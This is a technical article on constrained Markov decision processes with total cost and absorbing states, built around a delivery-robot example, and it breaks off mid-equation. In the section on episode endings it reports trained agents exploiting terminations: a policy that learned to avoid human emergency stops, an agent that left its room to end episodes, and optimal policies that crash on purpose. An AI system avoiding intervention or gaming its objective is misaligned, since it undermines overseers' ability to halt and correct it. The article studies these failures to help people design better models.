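# Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost and absorbing states

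## Background: episodes, absorbing states and cost budgets

A constrained Markov decision process with total cost models a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty in a task that comes to an end. One attempt at the task is called an episode. An episode runs until it reaches an end state, such as a goal or a failure, and incurs costs along the way, which may represent time, fuel, money or the risk of damage. The aim is to minimize the average total of one cost per episode while keeping the average total of each other cost within its budget. A cost late in the episode counts as much as the same cost at the start.

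Many planning problems take this form. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane whose route should burn as little fuel as possible while avoiding bad weather and meeting timing requirements. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider family of constrained Markov decision processes as the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error under safety constraints.

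### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, transition probabilities and costs. At each step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ a decision-maker observes the current state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The step costs $c(s_t, a_t)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Much of the literature on learning uses rewards to maximise, while the literature on planning uses costs to minimise; a reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

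Suppose a delivery robot has one working state, in which it is still under way, and two end states, goal and failure. In the working state it can choose between two actions, "fast" and "careful". The action "fast" reaches the goal with probability 0.5, fails with probability 0.05 and leaves the robot in the working state with probability 0.45. For "careful", these probabilities are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899. Every step costs 1, so the cost measures time.

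A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use everything that has happened so far, and it may choose at random. A stationary policy uses only the current state, though it may still randomise, and a deterministic policy never randomises. The robot has a choice of action in only one state, so its only policies that are both stationary and deterministic are to always go fast and to always go carefully. It has infinitely many others, such as going fast with probability 0.3 at every step, or going fast once and carefully from then on.

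### Absorption and total cost

An absorbing state is a state that the process never leaves and in which no further cost arises. Goal and failure states are both absorbing, and reaching either ends the episode. Mathematically, the process remains in that state forever, so episodes of different lengths can all be treated as infinite sequences. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, state the condition for a set of end states by requiring that, from any state in the set, every action leads back into the set with probability 1.

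The definition includes "no further cost" to keep total costs finite. If the failure state went on costing 1 per step, a single failure would have infinite total cost, and every policy with any chance of failing would have infinite expected total cost. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, prove the general version for models with finitely many states and actions. If all the totals are finite, the expected reward (or cost) per step is zero in every recurrent state, meaning a state to which the process is certain to return.

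A transient state is a state whose expected number of visits is finite under a given policy, so the same state can be transient under one policy and not under another. Suppose the robot had a third action, "wait", which left it in the working state with certainty. Under "always wait" it would visit the working state infinitely often, so that state would not be transient, though it still would be under "always fast".

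The absorption time $T$ is the number of steps until the process reaches an absorbing state, with $T = \infty$ if it never does. A policy is proper if it reaches an absorbing state with probability 1, and improper otherwise. The total cost of a policy $\pi$ is the expected undiscounted sum of a cost from the start until absorption:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

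The sum stops at $T-1$ because the last cost arises on the step that leads into the absorbing state. For example, a robot that delivers its parcel on its first move has $T = 1$ and incurs one cost. If each step has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the expected absorption time $\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$. Whether this total is finite depends on the model and the policy.

Two other criteria are common. The discounted cost multiplies the cost at step $t$ by the $t$-th power of a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

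$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

As long as the individual costs have an upper limit in size, this sum is finite whether or not anything ever ends. In exchange, the same accident weighs less the later it happens: with $\gamma = 0.99$, an accident at step 100 has about 37% of the weight of one at step 0. The long-run average cost divides the sum by the elapsed time:

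$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

This average suits a system with no natural end, such as a server that works through a queue year after year. It is useless for the robot, because the always-fast and always-careful policies both have finite totals. A finite total divided by an ever larger $n$ goes to zero, so both policies have an average of zero.

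### The constrained problem

A constrained MDP has several cost functions on the same states and actions. Write $c_0$ for the primary cost and $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for the secondary ones, and let $C_k(\pi)$ be the total cost that policy $\pi$ runs up in $c_k$. The problem is

$$\min_\pi \; C_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each number $d_k$ is a budget, an upper bound on a total cost. A policy that keeps within all its budgets is feasible. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* treats this form, in which the objective and all the constraints are expected sums of costs until absorption. When the end states are goals that the policy must reach with probability 1, researchers in automated planning call the problem a constrained stochastic shortest path problem (CSSP). Schmalz and Trevizan define a CSSP as minimizing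 the expected primary cost of reaching the goal while keeping the expected secondary costs within their budgets.

A budget of this kind limits the expected cost of an episode, so individual episodes can exceed it. For example, a policy that incurs no cost in half its episodes and a cost of 20 in the other half satisfies a budget of 10. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast such constraints with instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step with probability 1. An example is a torque limit on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit even once can cause irreversible damage.

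The probability of failure can also be written as an expected total cost. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it moves into the failure state. It can do so at most once per episode, so the expected sum of this cost equals the probability that the episode ends in failure. This cost depends on the next state, whereas $c(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), handle this by averaging over the possible next states. This gives a secondary cost of 0.05 for every fast step and 0.001 for every careful one. In standard form, the robot's problem is then to minimise the expected number of steps, subject to a failure budget of 0.05 per episode.

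### The robot's two simplest policies

Let $v$ be the expected number of steps from the working state under "always fast". The robot takes one step, and with probability 0.45 it stays in the working state, with an expected $v$ steps still to go. Hence $v = 1 + 0.45v$, which gives $v = 1/0.55 = 1.82$. Similarly, the failure probability $f$ satisfies $f = 0.05 + 0.45f$, so $f = 0.05/0.55$, or 9.1%. For "always careful", the probability of staying is 0.899, and the same method gives $1/0.101 = 9.90$ steps and a failure probability of $0.001/0.101$, or 0.99%.

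| Policy | Expected steps | Probability of delivery | Failure probability | Within the 5% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1.82 | 90.9% | 9.1% | No |
| Always careful | 9.90 | 99.0% | 0.99% | Yes |

With several working states, $v$ becomes a vector and the equation becomes a linear system. If $Q_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities among the transient states under a policy $\pi$, and $c_\pi$ is the vector of costs per step, then the total costs from each starting state are $v = (I - Q_\pi)^{-1} c_\pi$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse equals the infinite sum $I + Q_\pi + Q_\pi^2 + \cdots$, whose entries are expected numbers of visits. For the robot, $Q_\pi$ is the single number 0.45.

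Neither policy is a satisfactory answer. Always fast breaks the budget by a wide margin, even though its risk on each step is exactly 0.05. It is easy to confuse the two figures, but the budget covers the episode, and an episode may contain several risky steps. Always careful respects the budget and uses only a fifth of it, at more than five times the expected duration; about 12% of its episodes last longer than 20 steps. (The budget could also have been impossible. No policy for this robot fails less than 0.99% of the time, so a budget of 0.5% would leave nothing to choose from.)

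A better policy has to combine the two actions. Going fast on the first step and carefully afterwards takes 5.46 steps on average and fails in 5.4% of episodes, which is far quicker than always going carefully and only a little over budget. This policy has to remember whether it has made its first move, but a stationary policy that goes fast with probability 0.183 at every step also makes one fast step and 4.46 careful ones on average. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that in an absorbing model, where the expected absorption time is finite under every policy, any policy can be matched by a stationary one that uses each state-action pair the same expected number of times and therefore has the same total costs.

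Under standard assumptions, an ordinary shortest path problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Schmalz and Trevizan point out that a problem with constraints may need a randomised policy, because policies that are too costly on their own can still be part of a random combination that meets the budget in expectation. The right proportion for the robot can be found by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear.

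### Origins

Work on the unconstrained problem began in 1962, when Eaton and Zadeh studied how to intercept, in minimum expected time, a target that moves at random among finitely many positions. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis recount that Eaton and Zadeh took the pair of positions, pursuer's and target's, as the state, which turned the moving target into a fixed destination. Yu and Bertsekas (2012), in *Q-learning and policy iteration algorithms for stochastic shortest path problems*, also credit Eaton and Zadeh with the concept of a proper policy. Later authors called the problem "first passage" or "transient programming", and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis named it "stochastic shortest path". Their 1991 analysis became the modern reference point because it allowed positive and negative costs in the same model, whereas earlier theory had required all costs to have the same sign.

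Constraints came from a different line of work. Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, attribute absorbing models to Hordijk, and their study under constraints to Altman and to Feinberg and Rothblum. Eitan Altman published his theory for countably many states in two papers with the same main title. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1996) examines the expected visit counts that different classes of policies can achieve, and turns the control problem into an equivalent linear program with infinitely many variables. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) approaches the same problem with multipliers, which assign a weight to each constrained cost, and shows that under suitable conditions this gives the same optimal value. It also treats discounted cost as a special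 case of total cost. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) presents a unified theory for finite and infinite models, aimed at engineering problems such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high.

Most current work on learning instead keeps the discount factor. Kushwaha and colleagues include it in the objective and every constraint of their standard formulation. Undiscounted totals have nonetheless returned to wide use in training large language models, where, as Lee and Ryu observe, the system receives a single reward at the end of each episode, while most rigorous convergence theory still assumes a discount factor below 1.

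## Deciding what ends an episode and what counts as cost

Before solving a total-cost model, the modeler has to decide which states count as goals, which count as failures, and which costs accumulate until the episode ends. These choices interact because ending an episode stops all running costs, so a careless choice can make failure the lowest-cost way to finish.

### Goals, failures and other endings

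*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first appeared in 2005) divides end states into "error states", which are undesirable or dangerous to enter, and all others. For example, a chemical plant may explode when temperature or pressure passes a threshold. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) defines error states more concretely as those in which control ends with damage or injury to the learning system or to anything outside it. In other end states, control ends normally. The failures in its four test tasks are a car crash, a fallen pole, a helicopter crash and the bankruptcy of a simulated company.

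Some episodes end in neither a goal nor a failure. Suppose the delivery robot could "give up", an action that takes the parcel back to the depot in one step and damages nothing. Giving up takes the least possible time and never fails, so it would be optimal under every failure budget, and no parcel would ever arrive. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the probability of reaching a goal equals one minus the failure probability only if every episode ends in one or the other. A designer who cares about delivery has to include it in the model, either through a penalty for every ending other than the goal or, as in a CSSP, through a requirement to reach the goal with probability 1. (The robot could not meet that requirement, since even "always careful" fails in 0.99% of episodes.) *RLVP: Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome* (2026) describes a similar "inaction trap" in policies trained with penalties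 on individual steps. The policy drifts into behaviour that incurs no penalties and achieves nothing, and a reward for the outcome keeps it working towards completion.

### Failure probability as a total cost

Assigning the robot a cost of 0.05 per fast step and 0.001 per careful step already expresses its failure probability as a total cost, but setting these costs requires knowing the failure probability of each kind of step. Geibel and Wysotzki's construction requires only a signal that a learning system can observe.

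Let $\Phi$ be the set of failure states and $\Gamma$ the set of all other end states. Add one extra state $\eta$, and let every state in $\Phi$ or $\Gamma$ lead to $\eta$ on the next move, whatever the action. Now $\eta$ is the only absorbing state. Charge 1 for a move from a failure state to $\eta$, and 0 for every other move:

$$\bar c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \in \Phi \text{ and } s_{t+1} = \eta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

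The extra move adds nothing to the primary cost, so the robot's episodes do not become longer on paper. An episode can make the move from $\Phi$ to $\eta$ only once, so its undiscounted charges sum to 1 if it fails and to 0 if it does not. The expected sum is again the failure probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \bar c_t\right] = \Pr_\pi(\text{failure}).$$

An episode that never ends contributes 0, so this total stays finite even under an improper policy. Geibel and Wysotzki count the cost when the process leaves a failure state, rather than when it enters one, so that the formula is also correct for an episode that starts in a failure state.

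The equality holds only without discounting. With a discount factor, the total becomes what Geibel and Wysotzki call the discounted risk. They note that it never exceeds the true failure probability and suggest using it to stop their learning algorithm from oscillating. Current practice often combines the charge with discounting. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), two constrained baselines incur a cost of 1 for each unhealthy termination, such as a fall, against a limit of 0.05. Their discount factor for costs is 0.99, so the limit applies to the discounted risk rather than the failure probability.

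### Hazards, visits and resources

A hazard need not end the episode. The robot might cross a wet floor, drive on, and cross it again later. If the budget is to limit the probability of ever touching the wet floor, only the first visit should incur a cost, so the state must record whether the robot has already been there. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) adds one bit to the state for this purpose. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 once the process has visited the hazardous region, and the cost of being in the region is multiplied by the bit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) uses the same method and notes that the original state and the bit together have the Markov property. Adding the bit can make the state space up to twice as large.

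A designer can avoid the extra bit by ending the episode at the first violation. Geibel and Wysotzki do this for a tank whose level and contents must stay within limits while its outflow stays close to a target. The running cost is the squared difference between the outflow and the target. Further violations would not count, so after the first one the controller could hold the outflow exactly at the target for the remaining time and add no cost. Ending the episode there therefore leaves the best achievable total unchanged. For the robot, whose running cost continues until delivery, ending the episode at a violation would change the problem by removing the remaining cost.

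Without the bit, each step in the hazardous region adds one to the cost, so the expected total is the expected number of visits. Chow and colleagues suggest this measure for system maintenance, where equipment can tolerate a certain number of visits to a bad condition. They also show that the probability of ever entering the region is at most the expected number of visits, so a policy that meets a limit on expected visits also meets the same limit on the probability. The converse is false, since a robot that reaches the wet floor in 4% of episodes and then spends five steps there satisfies a 5% limit on the probability but has an expected 0.2 visits.

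Resource use fits the same form, with the amount used per step as the cost. Suppose a fast step drains 3 units of charge from the battery and a careful step drains 1. "Always fast" then uses $3 \times 1.82 = 5.5$ units per episode on average, and "always careful" uses 9.9 because the careful robot is on the road much longer. Both meet an expected budget of 10 units, but 34% of the careful episodes last more than 10 steps, and a battery that holds only 10 units would run flat in those. If running flat is the main danger, the state should include the remaining charge, and an empty battery should count as a failure.

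| What the budget limits | Charge | Added to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ending in failure | 1 on leaving a failure state | Nothing |
| Probability of ever entering a hazard | 1 on the first visit | One bit |
| Expected visits to a hazard | 1 on every visit | Nothing |
| Expected resource use | Amount used in the step | Nothing |

### Time limits

Most simulated episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the right way to model this limit depends on its purpose. The limit is part of the task if, for example, a customer rejects parcels that arrive after step 20. If an engineer resets the simulator every 20 steps to vary the robot's starting position, the limit only interrupts data collection.

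When a time limit is part of the task, reaching it truly ends the episode, and the state must include the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues describe the model as a stack of copies of the original, one per step. Every action leads to the next copy, and the last copy leads to an end state. With a deadline of 20 steps, the robot has 20 working states instead of one. On its last step, "careful" delivers with probability 0.1 and "fast" with probability 0.5, so it may well be right to choose "careful" at first and "fast" near the deadline. Such a policy is stationary in the larger model but not in the original.

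If the state leaves out the remaining time, the episode appears to end at random, in any state, with a probability that depends on the policy. For example, if the agent (the learning system) stays in its first state for a whole episode of $N$ steps, the episode appears to have a $1/N$ chance per step of ending there. If the agent leaves at once, that chance is zero. Pardo and colleagues show the problem with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but jumping leads to a trap that gives a reward of $-1$ per step until time runs out. The best plan is to jump on the last step. A deterministic policy that doesn't know the remaining time must either jump at once or never jump, and in any episode longer than one step, neither earns a positive total reward.

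Another of their tasks resembles the delivery robot. A car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue advances it with probability 0.5, while overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 and causes a collision with probability 0.1. An agent given the remaining time learned to adjust its overtaking to that time and to its distance from the exit. Without the remaining time, the same algorithm learned worse strategies, which varied with its random starting values.

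A cut-off that serves only data collection must not appear in the model as an ending, because the task would have continued. Many learning methods update their estimate of the remaining cost $V(s)$ after each step towards the target

$$\begin{cases} c & \text{at a true ending,} \\ c + V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cut-off,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the cost just incurred and $s'$ the next state. (Pardo and colleagues write this with rewards and a discount factor.) Treating the cut-off as a true ending drops $V(s')$ and sets all later costs to zero. If episodes stopped after five steps, "always careful" would then appear to take 4.1 steps instead of 9.9.

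The two treatments can lead to very different behaviour in the same simulator. Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to hop forward. When they made a 300-step limit part of the task, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When they used 200-step episodes and treated the cut-off as an interruption, it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

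For tasks like the robot's, where the aim is to reach a goal in minimum time, *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the time limit on an episode is a setting of the learning method, which an engineer can tune without altering the problem. The limit still matters for learning because it affects how often an untrained policy reaches the goal by chance.

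Interventions raise the same question. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can halt the robot with an emergency stop. When the learning algorithm treated the stop as a true ending, an early end meant losing all later reward. The policy therefore avoided interventions above all else, even when they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. Recording the stop as an interruption and keeping the next state in the update fixed the problem.

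### How an ending can reward failure

In that experiment, ending early meant losing the rewards that later steps would have earned. When steps have a cost instead, ending early lowers the total cost. Suppose the robot has a third action, "crash", which moves it to the failure state in one step. No policy can finish sooner, so if time is the only cost, the optimal policy without constraints is to crash immediately.

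A failure budget limits this behaviour without necessarily removing it. "Always fast" fails in 9.1% of episodes, so a budget of 20% leaves room for more failures. Let the robot crash at the start of a fraction $p$ of its episodes and go fast in the rest. The budget is used up when

$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{0.05}{0.55} = 0.2, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.12.$$

The average duration is $0.12 \times 1 + 0.88 \times 1.82 = 1.72$ steps, the lowest any policy can achieve within this budget. The optimal policy therefore chooses to wreck the robot in 12% of episodes, which shortens the average episode by a tenth of a step.

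With a budget of 5%, the optimal policy never crashes on purpose. Replacing a careful episode with a fast one saves 8.1 steps and adds 8.1 percentage points of failure, or about one step per point. Replacing a fast episode with a deliberate crash saves only 0.8 steps and adds 91 points, or less than a hundredth of a step per point. The policy therefore uses the budget to make episodes fast first, and adds deliberate crashes only at budgets above 9.1%, when there are no careful episodes left to replace.

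The sign of the running cost matters because of a simple identity. If a designer adds a constant $b$ to the cost of every step, the total cost of a policy becomes

$$C(\pi) + b\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T].$$

When all policies last equally long, this does not change their ranking. When durations differ, a positive $b$ favours short episodes and a negative $b$ favours long ones, regardless of how they end. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove an extreme version for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. They model death as an absorbing state with zero reward. If all other rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death; if they are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

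Trained systems show the same pattern. Irpan (2018) reports a colleague's agent that was meant to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Because negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones were hard to reach, the agent learned to leave the room quickly. Irpan heard the story secondhand and had not seen a video of it.

Better evidence comes from imitation learning, where a system learns its reward from an expert's demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines methods that train a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's, and reward the learner when its moves are classified as the expert's. These methods implicitly give end states a reward of zero. Early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the two, so one common reward formula gives mostly negative rewards, and learners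 commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Another formula gives only positive rewards, so learners commonly put off ending the episode. In the paper's three-state example, the expert goes straight to the goal, but a detour through a loop earns 1.06 and the direct route earns 0.77.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both effects. With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit and the agent never learned the task. Negative rewards worked well when success was the only possible ending. In environments with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes but a lower success rate than rewards of mixed sign. The robot is in this situation when it can end an episode by crashing, so average episode length alone is a poor measure of progress. *DERAIL* (2020) offers a quick check for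 this bias, using two three-state tasks that differ only in whether every step earns +1 or −1. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to end early does well on the −1 task and badly on the other.

Designers can also use the effect on purpose. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a simulated character learns to move like a reference animation. If the character falls, it earns no reward for the rest of the episode, so ending the episode early discourages falling.

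### Removing the incentive

The most direct remedy is to add a terminal cost to the primary cost whenever an episode ends in failure. If each failure costs as much as $M$ steps, "always crash" costs $1 + M$ and "always fast" costs $1.82 + 0.091M$, so "always crash" is the more costly policy once $M$ exceeds about 0.9. $M$ can often be estimated from the consequences of failure. If fetching a broken robot and delivering its parcel by hand takes as long as 30 steps, then $M = 30$, and the 20% budget no longer leads to deliberate crashes.

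When there is no natural figure for the failure penalty, it can be based on the maximum length of an episode. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) trains a policy that receives a reward of −1 for each call to a simulator and may make at most $L$ calls. Without a further penalty, the policy could get the maximum total of zero by never calling the simulator, so the reward includes a penalty that brings every unsuccessful episode to a total of $-L-1$, one lower than the worst successful episode. Other designers choose large numbers. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car-like robot has to leave a narrow dead end. It receives 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash, while the rewards for individual movements are small.

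Geibel and Wysotzki object that a large penalty makes a policy avoid failure but doesn't show how likely failure remains. In the robot example, the best policy for every $M$ between 0.9 and 99.8 is "always fast", which fails in 9.1% of episodes. For every larger $M$ it is "always careful", which fails in 0.99%. No terminal cost makes a policy that fails in 5% of episodes the only optimal one. A terminal cost and a budget serve different purposes, and a model can contain both.

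Setting the budget below 9.1% also removes deliberate crashes in the basic example, but a tight budget doesn't remove them in every model. Suppose that in 1% of episodes the robot starts in mud, where the only alternative to crashing is a safe route of 200 steps. Crashing there saves 199 steps each time, or 1.99 steps averaged over all episodes, and uses one percentage point of the 5% budget. To compensate, the robot has to go carefully more often in its other episodes, which adds only about one step on average. The optimal policy therefore crashes in the mud, even though the budget is below 9.1%.

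Another option is to remove endings that depend on the agent's behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents from human judgements of their behaviour, replaced such endings in its simulated robot tasks with a penalty that the agent had to learn. It did so because endings leak information about the task. If an episode stops when the robot falls over, the ending already signals that falling matters. Kostrikov and colleagues kept the endings and let their method learn a reward for the absorbing state, so that an ending could be good or bad according to the expert's demonstrations.

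Finally, a designer can set a separate limit on avoidable failure. If the model distinguishes accidents from deliberate crashes, each can have its own charge and budget. With a budget of 20% for all failures and zero for deliberate crashes, "always fast" is optimal again. A zero budget has the same effect as deleting the crash action, which is simpler if the designer can identify that action. Often the designer can't, because the same steering and throttle commands that drive a vehicle can also crash it.

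The cost of an action can then be the amount by which its immediate failure probability exceeds that of the safest action in the same state. This cost is 0.999 for "crash", 0.049 for "fast" and 0 for "careful". "Always fast" accumulates 0.089 per episode on average, so a budget of 0.09 permits it and limits deliberate crashes to about 0.1% of episodes. Such a limit is most useful where many accidents are unavoidable and the overall failure budget has to be generous. However, because the cost covers only immediate failure, it misses actions that are harmless at first but lead to a state where every action is dangerous.

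## Checking that episodes end and totals are finite

If an episode never ends, its total cost is a sum of infinitely many terms and may not be finite. Before solving a model, a designer should check whether any policy can go on forever and what such a policy would cost. In a finite model, the designer can check the first with a simple search. Infinite models need stronger conditions.

### A single policy

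Suppose the robot's route consists of a road and a lobby. Under some fixed policy, a step on the road leaves the robot on the road with probability 0.5 and takes it into the lobby with probability 0.5. A step in the lobby takes it back to the road with probability 0.25, leaves it in the lobby with probability 0.25 and ends the episode with probability 0.5. The transition probabilities among the two working states form the matrix

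$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, the road first.

The sum $I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots$ gives the expected visits, as before, because the entry of $Q^t$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that a robot starting in $s$ is in $s'$ after $t$ steps. To find its value, multiply the first $n$ terms by $I - Q$. Everything in the middle cancels:

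$$(I - Q)(I + Q + \cdots + Q^{n-1}) = I - Q^n.$$

If the spectral radius of $Q$ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, then $Q^n$ shrinks to zero and the powers sum to $(I-Q)^{-1}$. Here the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0, and

$$(I-Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A robot that starts on the road spends an average of 3 steps there and 2 in the lobby, so its expected episode length is 5. One that starts in the lobby spends an average of 1 step on the road and 2 in the lobby. We can compute other totals from the same rows. For example, if each step in the lobby fails with probability 0.02 and the road is safe, an episode that starts on the road fails with probability $2 \times 0.02$, or 4%.

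The first row of $Q$ sums to 1, because no step on the road can end the episode. The episode can still end later, since the road leads to the lobby. Lee and Ryu recall that, for any policy in a finite model, the matrix of transitions among the transient states has a spectral radius below 1. If the robot can never leave some working state, the spectral radius of $Q$ is exactly 1. For instance, if the robot always waits, $Q$ is the single number 1, so $I - Q$ is zero and has no inverse.

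### A bound for every policy

A solver may consider any policy, so it isn't enough that one of them has a finite total. In a model with finitely many states and actions, a single bound can cover them all. Suppose that from every working state, and under every policy, the episode ends within $n$ steps with probability at least $p > 0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \le \frac{n}{p} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

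To prove this, divide the episode into blocks of $n$ steps. Whatever happened earlier, the policy's behaviour from the start of a block onwards is itself a policy, so the episode ends within that block with probability at least $p$. It therefore survives $k$ blocks with probability at most $(1-p)^k$. The expected length is the sum of the probabilities $\Pr_\pi(T > t)$, and each of the $n$ steps that follow the first $k$ blocks contributes at most $(1-p)^k$:

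$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(T > t) \le n \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-p)^k = \frac{n}{p}.$$

In the robot's basic model, every action ends the episode with probability at least 0.101, so $n = 1$ gives a bound of $1/0.101 = 9.90$ steps, which "always careful" attains. For the road and the lobby, $n = 1$ gives no bound, because a step on the road never ends the episode. The bound is 8 with $n = 2$ and 6.9 with $n = 3$, while the true value is 5. If no cost exceeds $c_{\max}$ in size on any step, no total cost exceeds $c_{\max}\, n/p$ in size, so the same check shows that the totals in the objective and all the constraints are finite.

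### Searching for traps

Suitable numbers $n$ and $p$ exist exactly when no policy can stay in the working states for ever. A search of the transition graph finds out:

1. Start with all working states and all their actions.
2. Delete every action that has a positive probability of leading to an end state or to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

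If some states remain, a policy that uses only the remaining actions never leaves them. If none remain, the episode has a positive probability of ending within as many steps as there are working states, whatever the policy. This is because each action in a state deleted in round $k$ may lead to an end state or to a state deleted earlier, so from that state the episode has a positive probability of ending within $k$ steps.

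In the robot's basic model, both "fast" and "careful" can reach the goal, so the search deletes both actions and then the working state. If the robot can also wait, the search keeps that action, because it leads only back to the working state. Traps can also span several states. A robot that can drive from the depot to the loading bay and back can do so for ever, although neither action keeps it in the same state.

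An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and reach any state from any other. In a finite model, an episode that never ends must eventually settle in an end component, because repeating an action that has some chance of leaving the set will eventually lead out of it. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) first find the largest end components and merge each into a single state, which is one way to handle a model that fails the check.

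The search depends only on which transitions are possible, but an estimate from data can miss some of them. If an action ends the episode with probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 uses of it will include no ending, and the search would then find a trap that doesn't exist. Wagner and colleagues prove that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable in their setting, where the aim is to visit certain states infinitely often. The number of samples for each state-action pair must grow in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is here a lower bound on certain non-zero transition probabilities.

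### Maximising the length of an episode

The search also gives no idea of how long episodes last. Suppose the modeller adds a one-in-a-billion chance that waiting ends the episode, perhaps to avoid zeros in a table of estimates. The model now passes, but "always wait" takes a billion steps on average. A second test therefore looks for the policy with the longest expected episode. Its length $w(s)$ from each working state $s$ satisfies

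$$w(s) = 1 + \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, w(s'),$$

where the sum runs over working states only.

We can solve this equation by starting with $w = 0$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, $w(s)$ is the greatest expected number of steps that any policy can take within the first $k$. For the basic robot, it rises towards 9.90. With the pure "wait" action, it equals $k$ and grows without limit. After five rounds the two values are 4.1 and 5, so stopping early can leave it unclear whether $w(s)$ has a finite limit.

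An inequality avoids this difficulty. Any non-negative function $w$ with

$$w(s) \ge 1 + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, w(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

proves that no policy lasts longer than $w(s)$ steps on average. Each step lowers the expected value of $w$ by at least 1, and $w$ can't fall below zero. For the basic robot, $w = 10$ is enough, since "fast" requires $10 \ge 5.5$ and "careful" requires $10 \ge 9.99$. "Wait" would require $w \ge 1 + w$, which no finite number satisfies.

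One can search for such a function with a linear program. Feinberg and Huang also describe a check for finite models that goes back to Eric Denardo. It runs in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however extreme the probabilities are.

### The shortest-path conditions

Many useful models fail these tests because they allow the robot to wait or to drive in circles. The theory of shortest paths accepts such models under two weaker conditions:

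- At least one policy is proper from every starting state.
- Every improper stationary policy has an infinite total cost from at least one starting state.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed in 1991 that, under these conditions, an unconstrained problem has an optimal policy that is stationary, deterministic and proper. The lowest total costs are also the only solution of the optimality equation, which sets the cost from each state equal to the minimum, over all actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected remaining cost.

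Suppose first that the robot can wait at a cost of 1 per step. "Always fast" is proper and "always wait" costs infinitely much, so both conditions hold. The optimality equation is

$$v = \min\{1 + v,\; 1 + 0.45v,\; 1 + 0.899v\},$$

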